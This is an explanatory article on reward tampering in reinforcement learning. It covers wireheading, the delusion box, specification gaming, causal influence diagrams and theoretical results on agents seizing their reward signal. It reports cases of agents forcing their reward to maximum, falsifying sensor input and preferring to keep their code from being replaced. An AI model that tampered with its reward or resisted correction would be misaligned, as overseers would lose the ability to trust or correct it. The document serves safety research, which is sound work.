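# Whether reward-maximising agents can have preferences over their own reward channel

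## What are reward, utility and the reward channel?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns how to act from numerical scores called rewards. Everything the agent interacts with is called the environment. After each action, the agent receives a reward and adjusts its behaviour so that it receives more reward. The method has produced strong programs for backgammon and Go, and developers of large language models use it with rewards based on human ratings.

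In a real machine, sensors take measurements, a program turns them into a numerical score, and a cable or memory address carries the score to the learner. This equipment is part of the world the agent acts on, so a capable enough agent could interfere with it. AI safety researchers have therefore asked whether such an agent would want to interfere, and whether it could prefer to seize the equipment, rewrite it, guard it against others or leave it alone. There is also a philosophical question about whether "want" means the same thing here as it does for a person.

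The word "reward" causes most of the confusion because writers use it for a number, for the rule that produces the number, and for whatever the designers hoped the number would measure.

### The loop and the return

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) illustrates several kinds of accident with a fictional robot that cleans up messes in an office. At each discrete time step, the robot receives an observation, such as a camera image, and picks an action, such as lowering its mop. One step later it receives a reward and a new observation. If the current state of the environment contains everything about the past that affects what happens next, the set-up is a Markov decision process, the field's standard mathematical model.

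The agent's aim in this model is a high total over time, and early rewards usually count for more than late ones. The total is the discounted return:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and γ (gamma) is a discount factor between 0 and 1. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the robot faces a coffee stain. It can rub the stain with a cloth, which brings a reward of 1 immediately and nothing in the next two steps, or fetch the mop, which brings nothing for two steps and then a reward of 2. The cloth has a return of 1 and the mop has a return of 0.9² × 2 = 1.62, so the robot should fetch the mop. If γ is 0.5, the mop's return is only 0.5, so the robot should use the cloth. Since the future is uncertain, the agent maximises the expected return, which is an average weighted by probability. If γ is 0.9 but there is an even chance that somebody has borrowed the mop, fetching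 it has an expected return of 0.81, so the robot should use the cloth.

At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 on every step forever has a return of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. If 1 is the highest possible reward, 10 is the highest possible return. A robot that gets a reward of 1 for cleaning on every fourth step, starting with the next one, has a return of about 2.9. The return depends only on the rewards and when they arrive, not on whether they came from clean floors or a jammed counter.

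Textbooks often add a stronger claim, called the reward hypothesis, that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number received over time. The position paper *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that the field should depart from three implicit assumptions, including this one. Engineers do write goals as rewards without believing that the hypothesis holds for every goal, and the problem of the reward channel arises whether or not they believe it.

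### One reward, from the floor to the learner

Suppose the office robot's designers want to score it −1 for every mess on the floor, and there are three messes. The intended reward, the one the designers would give if they could read the facts directly, is −3. But the learning algorithm has no direct access to the state of the floor, so the score has to reach it through intermediate steps.

The robot's sensor, a camera, takes a picture that shows only two of the three messes, because the third is behind a cabinet. The picture goes to the reward function, the rule that turns information about the world into a number. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) observes that this function is typically a computer program running on a nearby machine. The program counts two messes and returns −2, which is stored in memory until the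 learning algorithm reads it. The −2 that the algorithm reads is the reward signal. The reward channel is the whole physical route from the camera, through the program and memory, to the learning algorithm.

Many reward channels also include people. Because a good reward function is hard to write by hand, designers often train one on human feedback or let the user update it later. The raters and the link that carries the updates are then part of the channel.

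In the example, the reward signal is already wrong by one mess, even though the agent has done nothing improper. If the agent could act on the channel, it could cover the lens, which would make the count zero and the reward 0, the highest score the unedited program can give. It could also edit the program to return 100 whatever the picture showed, or overwrite the stored number, which would have the same effect without changing the program's text. Everitt and colleagues call all such interference reward tampering, and classify it by what the agent interferes with. Reward-function tampering is inappropriate influence on the implemented reward function, including its output and the feedback that trains it. Input tampering is inappropriate influence on the information the reward function receives about the world.

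The designers assume, perhaps without saying so, that certain conditions will hold under which the implemented reward function matches the intended one, or comes to match it. The agent's influence on the reward function is inappropriate, and counts as tampering, if it makes one of those conditions fail. Asking the user a sensible question may also change the reward function, but by this definition it need not be tampering.

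An agent may need little physical access to control its own reward. Some versions of a Super Mario game contain a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making particular sequences of moves in the game. An agent whose reward was the game score could in principle exploit this bug to set the score directly, using only the ordinary buttons.

### Reward is one kind of utility

A utility function ranks possible histories or states of the world, and it can depend on anything in them. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, state the relation to reward exactly. They describe a history as a sequence of actions and percepts, where a percept is whatever the environment sends back. A utility function u assigns each history so far a number between 0 and 1, and the agent maximises the expected discounted sum of these numbers.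 To get reinforcement learning, split every percept into an observation o and a reward r, and set

u(history up to step t) = rₜ

The utility of a history is then the last reward received. Everything else in the history matters only as evidence about rewards to come.

Two short histories illustrate the difference. In one, the robot mops the floor, sees a clean floor and receives a reward of 1. In the other, it covers its lens, sees darkness and also receives 1. A reward maximiser, an agent that ranks futures by the reward signal it will receive, has no reason to prefer either history if the rewards that follow are also equal. A utility function that takes the robot's actions into account can score mopping above covering the lens. Everitt and colleagues regard this as the main advantage of utility functions over rewards. A utility function that considers only whether a mess is in view lacks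 this advantage, because it scores covering the lens as highly as mopping.

A utility function need not depend on reward or on how tidy a floor is. A knowledge-seeking agent assigns more utility to a history the less probable it had considered that history, so it seeks surprises. In other proposals, the agent learns its utility function over time.

### Where textbooks draw the boundary

Textbook models put the source of reward outside the agent. By convention, anything the agent cannot change at will belongs to the environment, so a robot's motors, its camera and the chip that computes its reward all count as environment, even though they are inside its body. Another reason to put the reward computation outside the agent is that it defines the task, and an agent that could set it at will would have no task left. In these models, an agent may know exactly how its reward is computed but cannot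 alter the computation.

This reasoning has a gap when applied to physical machines. Agents act on their environment, so once the reward computer counts as part of the environment, whether the agent can reach it depends on arms, cables and passwords, not on a line in a diagram. Everitt and colleagues remark in the 2021 paper that for an agent interacting with the wider world, the "state" in a Markov decision process might best be the state of the entire universe. The state then includes the reward computer as well as the mop. The ordinary model has one fixed reward function, so their formal model instead gives the reward function a parameter that can change from step to step, and keeps a separate parameter for the intended reward.

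The textbook picture handles damage to the agent itself even less well. Arbital's *Cartesian agent-environment boundary*, an entry in an online AI alignment reference, describes a set-up in which only sensory information enters the agent and only motor outputs leave it. If such an agent drops an anvil on its own head, the worst that can follow is an unpleasant percept, whereas a real anvil would smash the computer. A companion entry, Arbital's *Cartesian agent*, contrasts this with a "naturalistic agent", which is made of the same atoms as its surroundings, as humans are. It adds that people in AI alignment usually associate Cartesian agents with optimising for sensory rewards. If so, the standard picture of a reward maximiser tacitly assumes that nothing in the world can break or rewrite the maximiser. Everitt and colleagues called the standard model unrealistic in 2016 for agents that are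 part of their environment, because a machine with versatile limbs can usually find some way to damage its internals or reprogram itself, and is more likely to find one the more intelligent it is.

### Planner, algorithm and policy

The claim "the agent wants high reward" may be about an ideal planner, a learning algorithm or a trained policy. Evidence that it is true of one may not support it for another.

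An ideal planner is a mathematical object that has beliefs about what each action will lead to, computes the expected value of every option and takes the best. The formal work on tampering mostly concerns agents that optimise in this way, often by definition. In the 2021 paper, for example, Everitt and colleagues use "RL agent" for any agent that optimises a cumulative reward signal.

A learning algorithm is a procedure for changing behaviour in response to reward. A simple version keeps an estimate of how much reward each action brings and moves that estimate part of the way towards each new result. If the estimate for mopping is 0.5, the reward is 1 and the step size is 0.1, the new estimate is 0.5 + 0.1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.55. Reward is an input to this calculation, which doesn't involve future rewards or any comparison between reward channels.

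An algorithm of this sort also learns only from what it has tried. In a standard test with 2,000 random problems, each offering ten options, a learner that always took the option with the highest current estimate found the best one in only about a third of the problems. In the rest, its first few tries of the best option gave disappointing results, and it never tried that option again. If a robot that learns this way has never covered its camera lens, its estimates give it no reason to start. An ideal planner with an accurate model of the camera would predict the benefit without trying it.

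A trained policy is the mapping from an agent's observations to its actions that a learning algorithm produces. In current systems it is usually a neural network, and it can keep working without a reward signal after training ends. People disagree about whether training on reward tends to produce a policy that cares about reward, and a theorem about ideal planners cannot settle the question. The 2021 paper sets aside the case in which a learned model is itself an optimiser with its own objective.

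The word "policy" is also ambiguous. In the 2016 framework of Everitt and colleagues, a policy maps entire histories to actions. Q-learning, a common algorithm that revises its estimates for each action in each state, follows one fixed policy in this sense because its rule for revising estimates never changes. If "policy" instead means the map from the present state to an action, Q-learning's policy changes constantly as it learns.

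### Rats, wireheads and loopholes

An agent that takes control of its own reward is popularly said to be "wireheading". The term came to AI from science fiction, which drew on experiments with rats. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *Biographical Memoirs* (1999), the psychologist James Olds was testing a rat in an open field, using a hand-held button to send quarter-second bursts of current through an electrode in its brain. He noticed that the rat kept returning to where it had received the last burst. After tests in a lever box, Olds and Milner published the discovery in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions* (1954). The review *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry* notes that the position of the first electrode's tip was never definitively verified, though x-rays suggested it was in or near the septal area.

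In one version of the box, the pedal lay under the only opening, so rats stepped on it even when it did nothing, about 25 times in the first hour and five times an hour or less after that. When the pedal delivered current, they pressed it 200 times or more in the first hour. Some rats neglected food and sleep.

In a 1969 novella by Larry Niven, a detective finds a man dead in a locked apartment, apparently starved, with a device plugged into his head that sent current to the pleasure centre of his brain. Niven called such a person a "wirehead", and writers on AI adopted the word for systems that hack their own reward channel.

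The rats are an imperfect model of a planner that infers that the wire exists and goes to find it. The experimenters implanted the electrode and built the lever, and the rats learned what the lever did by pressing it.

Some authors reserve "wireheading" for tampering with the reward program or its output, while others use it for nearly all tampering. The narrower sense is more useful, so here wireheading means reward tampering in which the agent forces its own reward signal to a high value. Feeding the reward function false input can also produce a high signal. Theorists study an idealised form of this, the delusion box, in which the agent can choose what it observes.

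Specification gaming is a different failure, in which the agent earns reward through an unintended solution without interfering with the reward channel. In a case described in 1998, researchers at the Niels Bohr Institute trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for moving towards the goal but did not penalise it for moving away, so it learnt to ride in circles near the starting point. The measurements were accurate, and the reward was calculated as written and delivered intact, but the designers had written the wrong rule. Amodei and colleagues use "reward hacking" to cover both gaming and tampering, and describe it as a generalisation of the wireheading problem, whereas Everitt and colleagues exclude gaming from reward tampering.

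The exclusion matters for an agent's preferences over its channel because a program that circles on a bicycle has given no sign of any attitude to the equipment that scores it. Some cases are still hard to classify. Amodei and colleagues imagine the office robot disabling its own vision, which is plainly tampering. They also imagine it covering messes with material it cannot see through. This fits the definition of input tampering because the robot has falsified the information the camera provides, even though the camera still works perfectly. The 2021 paper mentions a harder case, the hypothesis that social media algorithms influence their users' emotional state to collect more "likes". If the intended task is to serve useful content and the likes are there to measure usefulness, the users are part of the measuring apparatus, and an algorithm that manipulates their moods is tampering with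 its reward channel. If the company simply wanted likes, the algorithm is doing its task well.

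## When does an agent have a preference about its reward channel?

An agent has a preference about its reward channel when its world model distinguishes between states of the channel, such as a working cable and a severed one, and its objective ranks futures differently depending on the channel's state. To act on the preference, the agent must also be able to affect the channel. These conditions are easy to check for an ideal planner, because its designers wrote down the model and the objective. For a trained policy, researchers have to infer them from behaviour.

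### Preferences between outcomes

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as an agent's evaluation of one item relative to another, within a specified set of alternatives. Formal work usually starts from the relation "at least as good as". An agent strictly prefers X to Y if it ranks X at least as good as Y but not Y at least as good as X. It is indifferent if it ranks each at least as good as the other. If it ranks neither at least as good as the other, it has no preference between them and its ranking is incomplete.

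A ranking alone does not show how much better one outcome is than another. Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, proposed measuring this by comparing sure outcomes with lotteries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets out the four axioms that von Neumann and Morgenstern used:

- Completeness: for any two options, the agent ranks at least one as at least as good as the other.
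- Transitivity: if X is at least as good as Y, and Y as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
- Continuity: if Y ranks between X and Z, some lottery over X and Z is exactly as good as Y.
- Independence: if each of two options is mixed with the same chance of the same third outcome, their order does not change.

An agent's preferences satisfy all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms if and only if the agent ranks lotteries by the expected value of some utility function. The zero point and unit of that function are arbitrary.

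For an ideal planner the order is reversed, since the designers choose the utility function and the preferences follow from it. This is a thin notion of preference. According to the same entry, most philosophers think of a preference as a judgement that explains choices. Whether a planner's ranking counts as a desire is a further question.

### Ten steps with the office robot

Suppose the office robot works for ten steps. It can finish six tasks in that time, and each finished task brings a reward of 1 if the channel is working. The highest possible reward on any step is also 1. There is no discounting, so the return is simply the total signal. The ten steps could go in any of these ways:

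| Outcome | Tasks done | Total signal | Value to a reward maximiser | Value to a task counter | Description in a model without the channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: channel intact | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | six tasks |
| B: signal forced to its maximum | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | no tasks |
| C: channel cut | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 | six tasks |

The reward maximiser ranks the forced signal first, the intact channel second and the cut channel last. Lotteries show how strong these preferences are. Suppose an attempt to force the signal succeeds with probability p, and a failed attempt cuts the cable and sends the robot back to work, which leads to outcome C. The attempt has an expected value of 10p and leaving the channel alone is worth 6, so the reward maximiser should try if p is above 0.6 and is indifferent if p is exactly 0.6.

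The task counter's utility function is the number of tasks done, so it is indifferent between the intact channel and the cut one and prefers both to the forced signal. The same gamble is worth 6(1 − p) to it, because tasks get done only if the attempt fails. Any chance of success therefore makes the gamble worse than working.

The third planner's model contains floors, mops and messes but no cable, program or memory. Its designers built in the assumption that the signal equals the number of tasks done, much as a textbook model treats the reward function as given. The planner ranks six tasks above none, but it cannot rank the intact channel against the cut one, because both are "six tasks" in its model. The model also rules out any future with a signal of 10 and no tasks done.

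### Indifference and the absence of a preference

Given these outcomes, the task counter and the planner with no channel in its model would behave identically, working and doing nothing to save the cable. But the task counter compares two outcomes and finds them equal, while the other planner has only one outcome in its model and makes no comparison.

A common way to tell indifference from the lack of a preference is to improve one option slightly. An extra £10 a year should decide the choice for someone who is indifferent between two jobs, but it probably won't help someone who cannot compare a career in music with one in law. This method fails for the two robots, because either would accept a cut cable if it came with a seventh task, since seven tasks are better than six.

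More information does separate them. Suppose an engineer adds the cable to both models. The task counter still gives the intact and cut outcomes a value of 6 each. The other planner's ranking depends on how its designers specified its objective. If the objective was to add up the numbers that arrive, the planner now predicts that those numbers depend on the cable, and it adopts the reward maximiser's ranking. If the objective was to count tasks, it becomes indifferent between the two outcomes. If the designers defined the objective only for the states in the old model, the ranking is undefined until somebody extends the definition, which they could do in several ways.

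The encyclopedia's entry on preferences draws a similar distinction between incomplete rankings that an agent can complete in exactly one way and those it can complete in several. Most decision theorists require only that an incomplete ranking can be completed without breaking the other rules of rationality. Every ranking in the previous paragraph meets that requirement, so rationality alone does not determine what a planner will prefer once it learns about its channel. Ignorance of the channel is therefore a weaker safeguard than indifference to it. A planner that leaves its cable alone only because its model omits the cable may stop doing so after an upgrade.

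A planner of this kind can still damage the channel. The robot might pull out the cable to reach the dust behind it. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) discusses a parallel case from the philosophy of intention. Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He is so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead and caused his death, but he did not intend to kill him this way, because he did not know the pedestrian was his uncle. Similarly, the robot cuts its reward channel without intending to, because its model doesn't include the channel.

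A simple learning algorithm that only updates its reward estimates has no model of the reward channel. If it covers its camera lens by accident and receives more reward, it may do so again, and the behaviour then looks like a preference for tampering.

### Changing only the channel

We can test whether an agent has a preference about its reward channel by varying only the channel, holding everything else fixed, and seeing whether the agent's ranking changes. Everything else must be held fixed because statements of preference often leave out the background. In the encyclopedia's example, someone prefers having a dog to having a cat. This could mean that they prefer a dog and no cat to a cat and no dog. If they already have a cat, it could mean that they prefer having both animals to having only the cat.

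"The robot prefers an intact channel to a cut one" is ambiguous in the same way. If a reward-maximising robot completes six tasks either way, it prefers the intact channel because it receives a reward of 6 instead of 0. If it completes no tasks either way, it receives 0 in both cases and is indifferent. A tester therefore has to state what is held fixed, such as the number of completed tasks, and should repeat the comparison with different values.

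Comparing the intact channel with the forced signal fails the test because the number of tasks also changes. Suppose instead that a visitor forces the signal to its maximum while the robot keeps working. The robot completes six tasks and the signal totals 10. The task counter values this outcome at 6, the same as the intact one, so it valued the forced signal less in the table only because fewer tasks were completed.

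Comparing the intact channel with the cut one keeps the tasks fixed but changes both the cable and the reward signal. Suppose instead that the original cable is dead and a spare delivers the same total reward of 6. A reward maximiser is indifferent between this outcome and the one with the original cable intact, so its preference for a working cable is instrumental. An agent that still ranked the original cable higher, all else being equal, would have a final preference for that cable.

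The Independence axiom requires an agent to disregard risks that are the same under both options. If a power cut is 30 per cent likely whatever the state of the cable, and would have the same result either way, the agent must rank the two options as if that chance did not exist. A tester cannot use the axiom to ignore the number of tasks, because that number is part of each outcome and may change how much the agent values the channel.

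The tester must also set the state of the channel rather than wait for it to vary. Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Machine Learning*, explain the difference with a lawn sprinkler. The season affects both how long the sprinkler runs and how much it rains. If a farmer looks up the days when the sprinkler ran for ten minutes, those days are also evidence about the season, whereas setting the timer to ten minutes gives no such evidence. Likewise, a robot's channel may have failed by itself on days with power cuts, when the robot also had fewer tasks to do.

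For an ideal planner, the tester can check the utility function directly. For a trained policy, Ward and colleagues propose a behavioural version of the test, based on the agent's reasons for acting. An agent intended an outcome if some other action would be just as good for the agent once the outcome was guaranteed anyway. For example, Alice waters her plants to make them grow, so she would stop if they were certain to grow without water.

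Suppose a robot spends the day beside its reward cable, and engineers then enclose the cable in a steel duct. If the robot was there to protect the cable, and its model represents the duct as secure, it should leave. If it was there to use a nearby charging point, it should stay.

Ward and colleagues apply the idea to CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to collect a coin. By default, the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers placed it in front of an agent trained on such levels, the agent still ran to the end, so getting the coin could not by itself explain its behaviour. An agent trained with coins in many places did change its route. By the behavioural definition, only the second agent intended to get the coin, even though training had rewarded both for getting it.

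The method can also give wrong answers. GPT-4, a language model, translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4 into English, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make C-4. Applied naively, the definition implies that GPT-4 had translated the text in order to teach the user to make C-4. It seems more likely that GPT-4 refused because the added sentence made the purpose of the request more obvious. The same problem could arise if researchers told an agent that its reward was guaranteed, since the message would also reveal that they were testing its interest in reward. Ward and colleagues prove that their behavioural definition agrees with the one based on the agent's own beliefs if the agent chooses an optimal policy under every intervention and switches policies only when the new one is strictly better. Trained models meet these conditions only approximately.

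### Signal, function, input and channel

"A preference about the reward channel" can mean a preference about the value of the signal, the content of the reward function, the truth of the function's input or the continued existence of the channel. An agent may have one of these without the others.

An intruder who overwrites the stored number after the program has run changes the value of the signal without changing the floor, the picture or the program. The learner then reads 10 instead of 6. The signal's value is the only one of the four that a reward maximiser cares about for its own sake.

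If an engineer edits the program to count emptied bins instead of mopped floors, the content of the function changes. If the robot can earn 6 under either version, a reward maximiser is indifferent to the edit. A current-reward-function agent, which judges futures by the program it has now, may object, because after the edit it would empty bins and leave the floors dirty. How such an agent treats its program depends on other details of its design, which theorems on self-modification make precise.

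If someone tapes a photograph of a clean floor over the camera lens, the input to the reward function becomes false. A reward maximiser has no final preference for true input, but true input may still be useful to it. In the reward-tampering paper, Everitt and colleagues point out that if the agent and the reward function share a camera, false input also deprives the agent of information it may need. If they have separate cameras, falsifying the reward function's input no longer has this drawback, so the agent has a stronger incentive to do it.

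The effect of losing the channel depends on how the software treats a missing signal. In the ten-step example, a dead channel counts as 0, which is the worst possible total. But under the earlier scheme of −1 for every mess, leaving three messes for ten steps gives −30, and even a hard-working robot will usually end up below zero. If a missing signal still counts as 0, cutting the cable at the start gives the best available total, so a reward maximiser prefers to cut it.

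The model in the reward-tampering paper has separate terms for most of these. At step t, the signal is

Rₜ = R(Sₜ; Θₜ)

where Sₜ is the state of the world and Θₜ is the current content of the reward function. When the function sees only a camera picture, the picture Oₜ takes the place of Sₜ, and a further parameter describes how the picture relates to the world. Taping a photograph over the lens changes that parameter and leaves Θₜ alone. There is no separate term for the channel's existence. A reward arrives at every step, so a modeller who wants to include a dead cable has to represent it as a change to one of the other terms.

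### What a causal influence diagram can rule out

Researchers use causal influence diagrams to work out which parts of the world an agent could gain by controlling. Squares represent the agent's decisions, diamonds represent what it maximises and circles represent everything else. An arrow into a circle or diamond means that one thing may affect another, while an arrow into a square marks something the agent knows when it decides. For a reward maximiser in the ten-step example, the diagram contains two routes:

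action → tasks done → total signal

action → reward program → total signal

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, define an instrumental control incentive on a variable X, meaning roughly that the agent can affect its utility by way of X. Take the agent's best decision and some alternative decision d. Now imagine that X takes the value it would have had under d, while the agent's actual decision still determines everything else. There is an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy,

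E[U with X as it would be under d] ≠ E[U]

where U is the agent's utility and E is the expected value, given what the agent knows when it decides.

Let X be the reward program, and let the robot choose between working and rigging the program. The reward maximiser does best by rigging it, for a total of 10. If the robot still did no work but the program were as it would have been had the robot worked, the program would be honest and count no tasks, so the total would be 0. Because this changes the total, the reward maximiser has an incentive to control the program. The task counter does best by working, for a value of 6. That value would still be 6 if the program were rigged while the robot worked, so the task counter has no such incentive.

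Everitt, Carey and colleagues prove that a diagram with a single decision admits an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if a chain of arrows leads from the decision through X to the utility. The "only if" half has a short proof. Without such a chain, either changing the decision doesn't affect X or changing X doesn't affect the utility, so the two expected values above are equal.

A diagram can rule out an incentive but cannot prove one, because "admits" means only that at least one set of numbers and rules fitting the diagram produces the incentive. An arrow shows that an effect is possible, but the actual effect may be zero. The reward-tampering paper gives the example of a reward function that already assigns the maximum reward to every state. The arrows through the program are still there, but a reward maximiser gains nothing by rigging the program, because the total is 10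 either way. A diagram also cannot show how strong an incentive is, and its conclusions hold only if the designers have drawn the causal arrows correctly.

Even so, ruling out an incentive can be useful. *Agent Incentives* considers a system that recommends posts to maximise clicks. Posts affect the user's opinions, and opinions affect clicks, so the system may gain by making the user's opinions more extreme. Designers can instead reward the system for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's original tastes. Changes in the user's opinions then no longer affect the reward, so the system has no incentive to cause them, provided the model predicts what the original user would have clicked on.

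Everitt, Carey and colleagues distinguish an instrumental control incentive from an older concept, the value of control. A variable has positive value of control if the agent could do better by setting it, whether or not any of its actions can affect it. Suppose a robot maximises reward, but the program that computes its reward runs in a building it can never enter or contact. The robot would still gain from a program rigged in its favour, so it prefers a future with one. But because its actions cannot affect the program, it has no instrumental control incentive, and its behaviour gives no sign of the preference. People often have preferences like this, as when someone with a lottery ticket prefers one result of the draw but cannot influence it.

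The arrows also depend on how many steps the model covers. Over ten steps, the task counter has no reason to care about the cable. In a twenty-step version, an engineer inspects the robot at the end of the tenth step and removes it if its channel is dead. The robot finishes twelve tasks with an intact channel and six with a cut one. The diagram now has a path from the robot's action through the cable and the engineer to the number of tasks, and the task counter prefers the intact channel as a means to finishing more tasks. In the reward-tampering paper, Everitt and colleagues exclude such effects from several of their results by assuming that the reward function is "private", meaning that it has no direct effect on the rest of the world.

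Ward and colleagues note that a diagram can represent either the world as it is or the world as the agent believes it to be. If a diagram of the actual office contains a chain through the reward program, controlling the program might increase the robot's reward, even if the robot has no model of the program. Researchers need a diagram of the robot's own model to find out what the robot prefers.

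## Would an agent that maximises its reward signal take control of it?

Like the reward-maximising office robot, any ideal planner that ranks futures by its reward signal will take control of that signal if its model includes a way to do so and the attempt looks worth the risk. Theorists have also worked out how confident such a planner must be, how it could discover the opportunity, and what it would do afterwards, but their results don't cover trained policies.

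### The delusion box

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) studies agents that can choose what they observe. They are variants of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent. AIXI considers every computer program that could be producing its observations, gives more weight to shorter programs, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No real computer could run it, but theorists use it to study agents whose learning and planning have no practical limits.

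The delusion box sits between the agent and the world. At each step, the agent chooses an ordinary action, which affects the world, and a program, which the box applies to whatever comes back from the world. At first the box passes everything through unchanged. If the agent writes a program that replaces every reward with 1, the maximum, it receives 1 from then on, whatever happens in the world. Ring and Orseau also assume that the program is hidden from the world, so nothing there can react to it.

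They compare four agents, which differ in what they value and how they weigh the future:

| Agent | What it values | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The reward in each observation | Sets the reward to 1 |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that show a goal achieved, the sooner the better | Displays those observations |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next observation | Displays a sequence that is easy to predict |
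| Knowledge-seeking | Ruling out as many possible worlds as it can | Does not use it consistently |

The reward-seeking agent needs some confidence that the box exists before it tries to use it. Let P be the probability it gives to the box, and let r̄ be the average reward per step that it would earn without using the box. If it tries the box, it gets 1 per step if the box exists and at worst 0 if it doesn't, so trying is worth at least P. If it doesn't try, it gets r̄ if the box exists and at best 1 if it doesn't, so not trying is worth at most Pr̄ + (1 − P). The agent will therefore use the box once

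P > Pr̄ + (1 − P)

which rearranges to

P > 1/(2 − r̄)

If r̄ is 0.5, the threshold is 1/1.5, or about 0.67. If r̄ is 0.9, it is 1/1.1, or about 0.91. An agent that already gets a lot of reward from honest work has less to gain from the box, so it needs to be more confident.

The agent may well switch before it reaches this threshold, because the derivation assumes the worst case for trying and the best case for not trying. If honest work brings r̄ whether or not the box exists, and a failed attempt still brings 0, then trying is worth P and working is worth r̄. The agent therefore tries as soon as P exceeds r̄ (0.5 or 0.9 in the two examples). If a failed attempt loses the agent no reward, any probability above zero is enough.

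The goal-seeking agent can need much less confidence to use the box. Its utility halves with each step of delay, so a goal reached after n steps is worth 2⁻ⁿ. If the box could make the goal appear finished in two steps and actually reaching it would take five, the agent uses the box once P exceeds 2²⁻⁵, or one in eight. As with the robot that checks only whether a mess is in view, giving the agent a goal instead of a reward does not prevent this.

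The prediction-seeking agent uses the box because it can predict a sequence it wrote itself more easily than a complex world. The knowledge-seeking agent has little use for the box for the same reason. Observations it wrote itself cannot rule out any of the worlds it considers possible, so it learns more by looking outside. Ring and Orseau argue this for a version of the agent that already knows its environment. They expect similar behaviour from the version that has to learn its environment, and conclude that a knowledge-seeker may be the most suitable of the four designs for a general artificial intelligence.

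They also compare the box with drug use. The reward-seeking agent overwrites only its reward, so it can still observe the world and reason about it. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace their observations, so they can no longer see the world. A reward maximiser that has taken control of its signal can therefore still notice someone trying to take it back.

### A demonstration in a gridworld

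*AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016) presents software that runs small approximations of AIXI and related agents in a web browser. In one demonstration, the agent moves around a maze of square tiles, one of which, called the dispenser, gives out rewards. Another tile lets the agent modify its sensors so that every later observation carries a reward of about 10¹⁶, the largest whole number the programming language can safely handle.

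The agent could plan six steps ahead. At first it searched the maze for the dispenser. Once the modification tile was within six steps, it stopped searching and went straight to the tile. After that, every action brought the same very large reward, and the agent did nothing useful.

Aslanides presents this as an illustration of something true almost by definition. The agent turned towards the tile before it had stepped on it, so its model must already have included the tile's effect. Ring and Orseau similarly assume that their agent has explored enough to give the box whatever probability the argument requires. Neither work explains how an agent would learn that it could control its reward.

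Another of Aslanides's experiments weakens the case for knowledge-seekers. He placed a source of random noise next to the agent's starting point. Two agents that value improbable observations, as Ring and Orseau's knowledge-seeker does, stopped exploring and watched the noise indefinitely. A third, which values changes in its own beliefs about the world, ignored the noise and explored normally. Ring and Orseau considered only deterministic worlds, which contain no true noise. In a world with real randomness, such an agent may not deceive itself, but it can still fixate on worthless observations.

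### When the agent's code can change

In Ring and Orseau's second model, unlike in the maze, the agent can lose the reward once it has it. The agent's code is stored in the world, where both the agent and its surroundings can rewrite it. At each step the agent proposes the next version of its code, but the world determines which version runs.

Ring and Orseau compare the reward-seeking agent with a survival agent, which has a utility of 1 on every step when its original code is intact and 0 otherwise. They argue that the two agents behave identically under these conditions:

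- The code can only be the original or one fixed replacement, a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and makes the box output 0.
- The box can change the reward while still passing on all the information from the world, including what the honest reward would have been.
- The agent already knows how its environment works and acts optimally.

While the original code is running, it sets the box to 1, so the agent receives the maximum reward. If the simpleton takes over, the reward falls to 0. The reward, like the survival agent's utility, is therefore 1 exactly when the original code is intact. The reward-maximising agent and the survival agent look equally far ahead, so they rank all futures in the same way.

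Ring and Orseau offer this as an informal argument, not a theorem, and suggest that it holds under reasonable circumstances beyond the special case. However, the argument depends heavily on the first condition. Suppose the world could also install a third program that did nothing except keep the box at 1. The reward would stay at 1 after the original code was replaced, so the reward maximiser would be indifferent to the replacement, while the survival agent would still resist it. The reward maximiser's preference for its own survival is therefore instrumental, like the office robot's preference for a working cable.

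Wanting to survive can also make an agent overly cautious. Ring and Orseau describe a world that deletes the agent's code for one step whenever the agent takes a certain action. After enough bad experiences, the survival agent never takes that action again, so it won't find out if the world later becomes safe.

### How the agent could find out

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) considers an agent that has to work out where its reward comes from. In the paper's example, a magic box (unrelated to the delusion box) displays a number between 0 and 1 that measures how good the universe is. A camera reads the number and sends it to the agent as a reward.

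Two hypotheses fit everything the agent has seen so far. The reward may be the number on the magic box, in which case the agent has to improve the universe to raise it. Or the reward may be the number the camera records, in which case putting a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera would work just as well. As long as the camera is pointing at the magic box, both hypotheses predict the same rewards.

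The agent can test the first hypothesis, that its reward is the number on the magic box, by holding the paper in front of the camera. If it receives a reward of 1 while the box shows a lower number, the hypothesis is false. But no experiment can refute the hypothesis about the camera, because every reward arrives through the camera. Cohen and colleagues describe this as a failure to separate a message from its referent, the thing the message is about. The designers send a large reward to indicate that something in the world is good, but the agent may conclude that sending the reward was the good thing.

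This alone doesn't show that the agent would do anything about it. The full argument has six assumptions, which Cohen restates and defends in a follow-up essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*:

1. The agent generates hypotheses about its unknown environment at least as well as a person would. These include hypotheses about the origin of reward.
2. The agent understands the costs and benefits of learning and acts rationally on that understanding.
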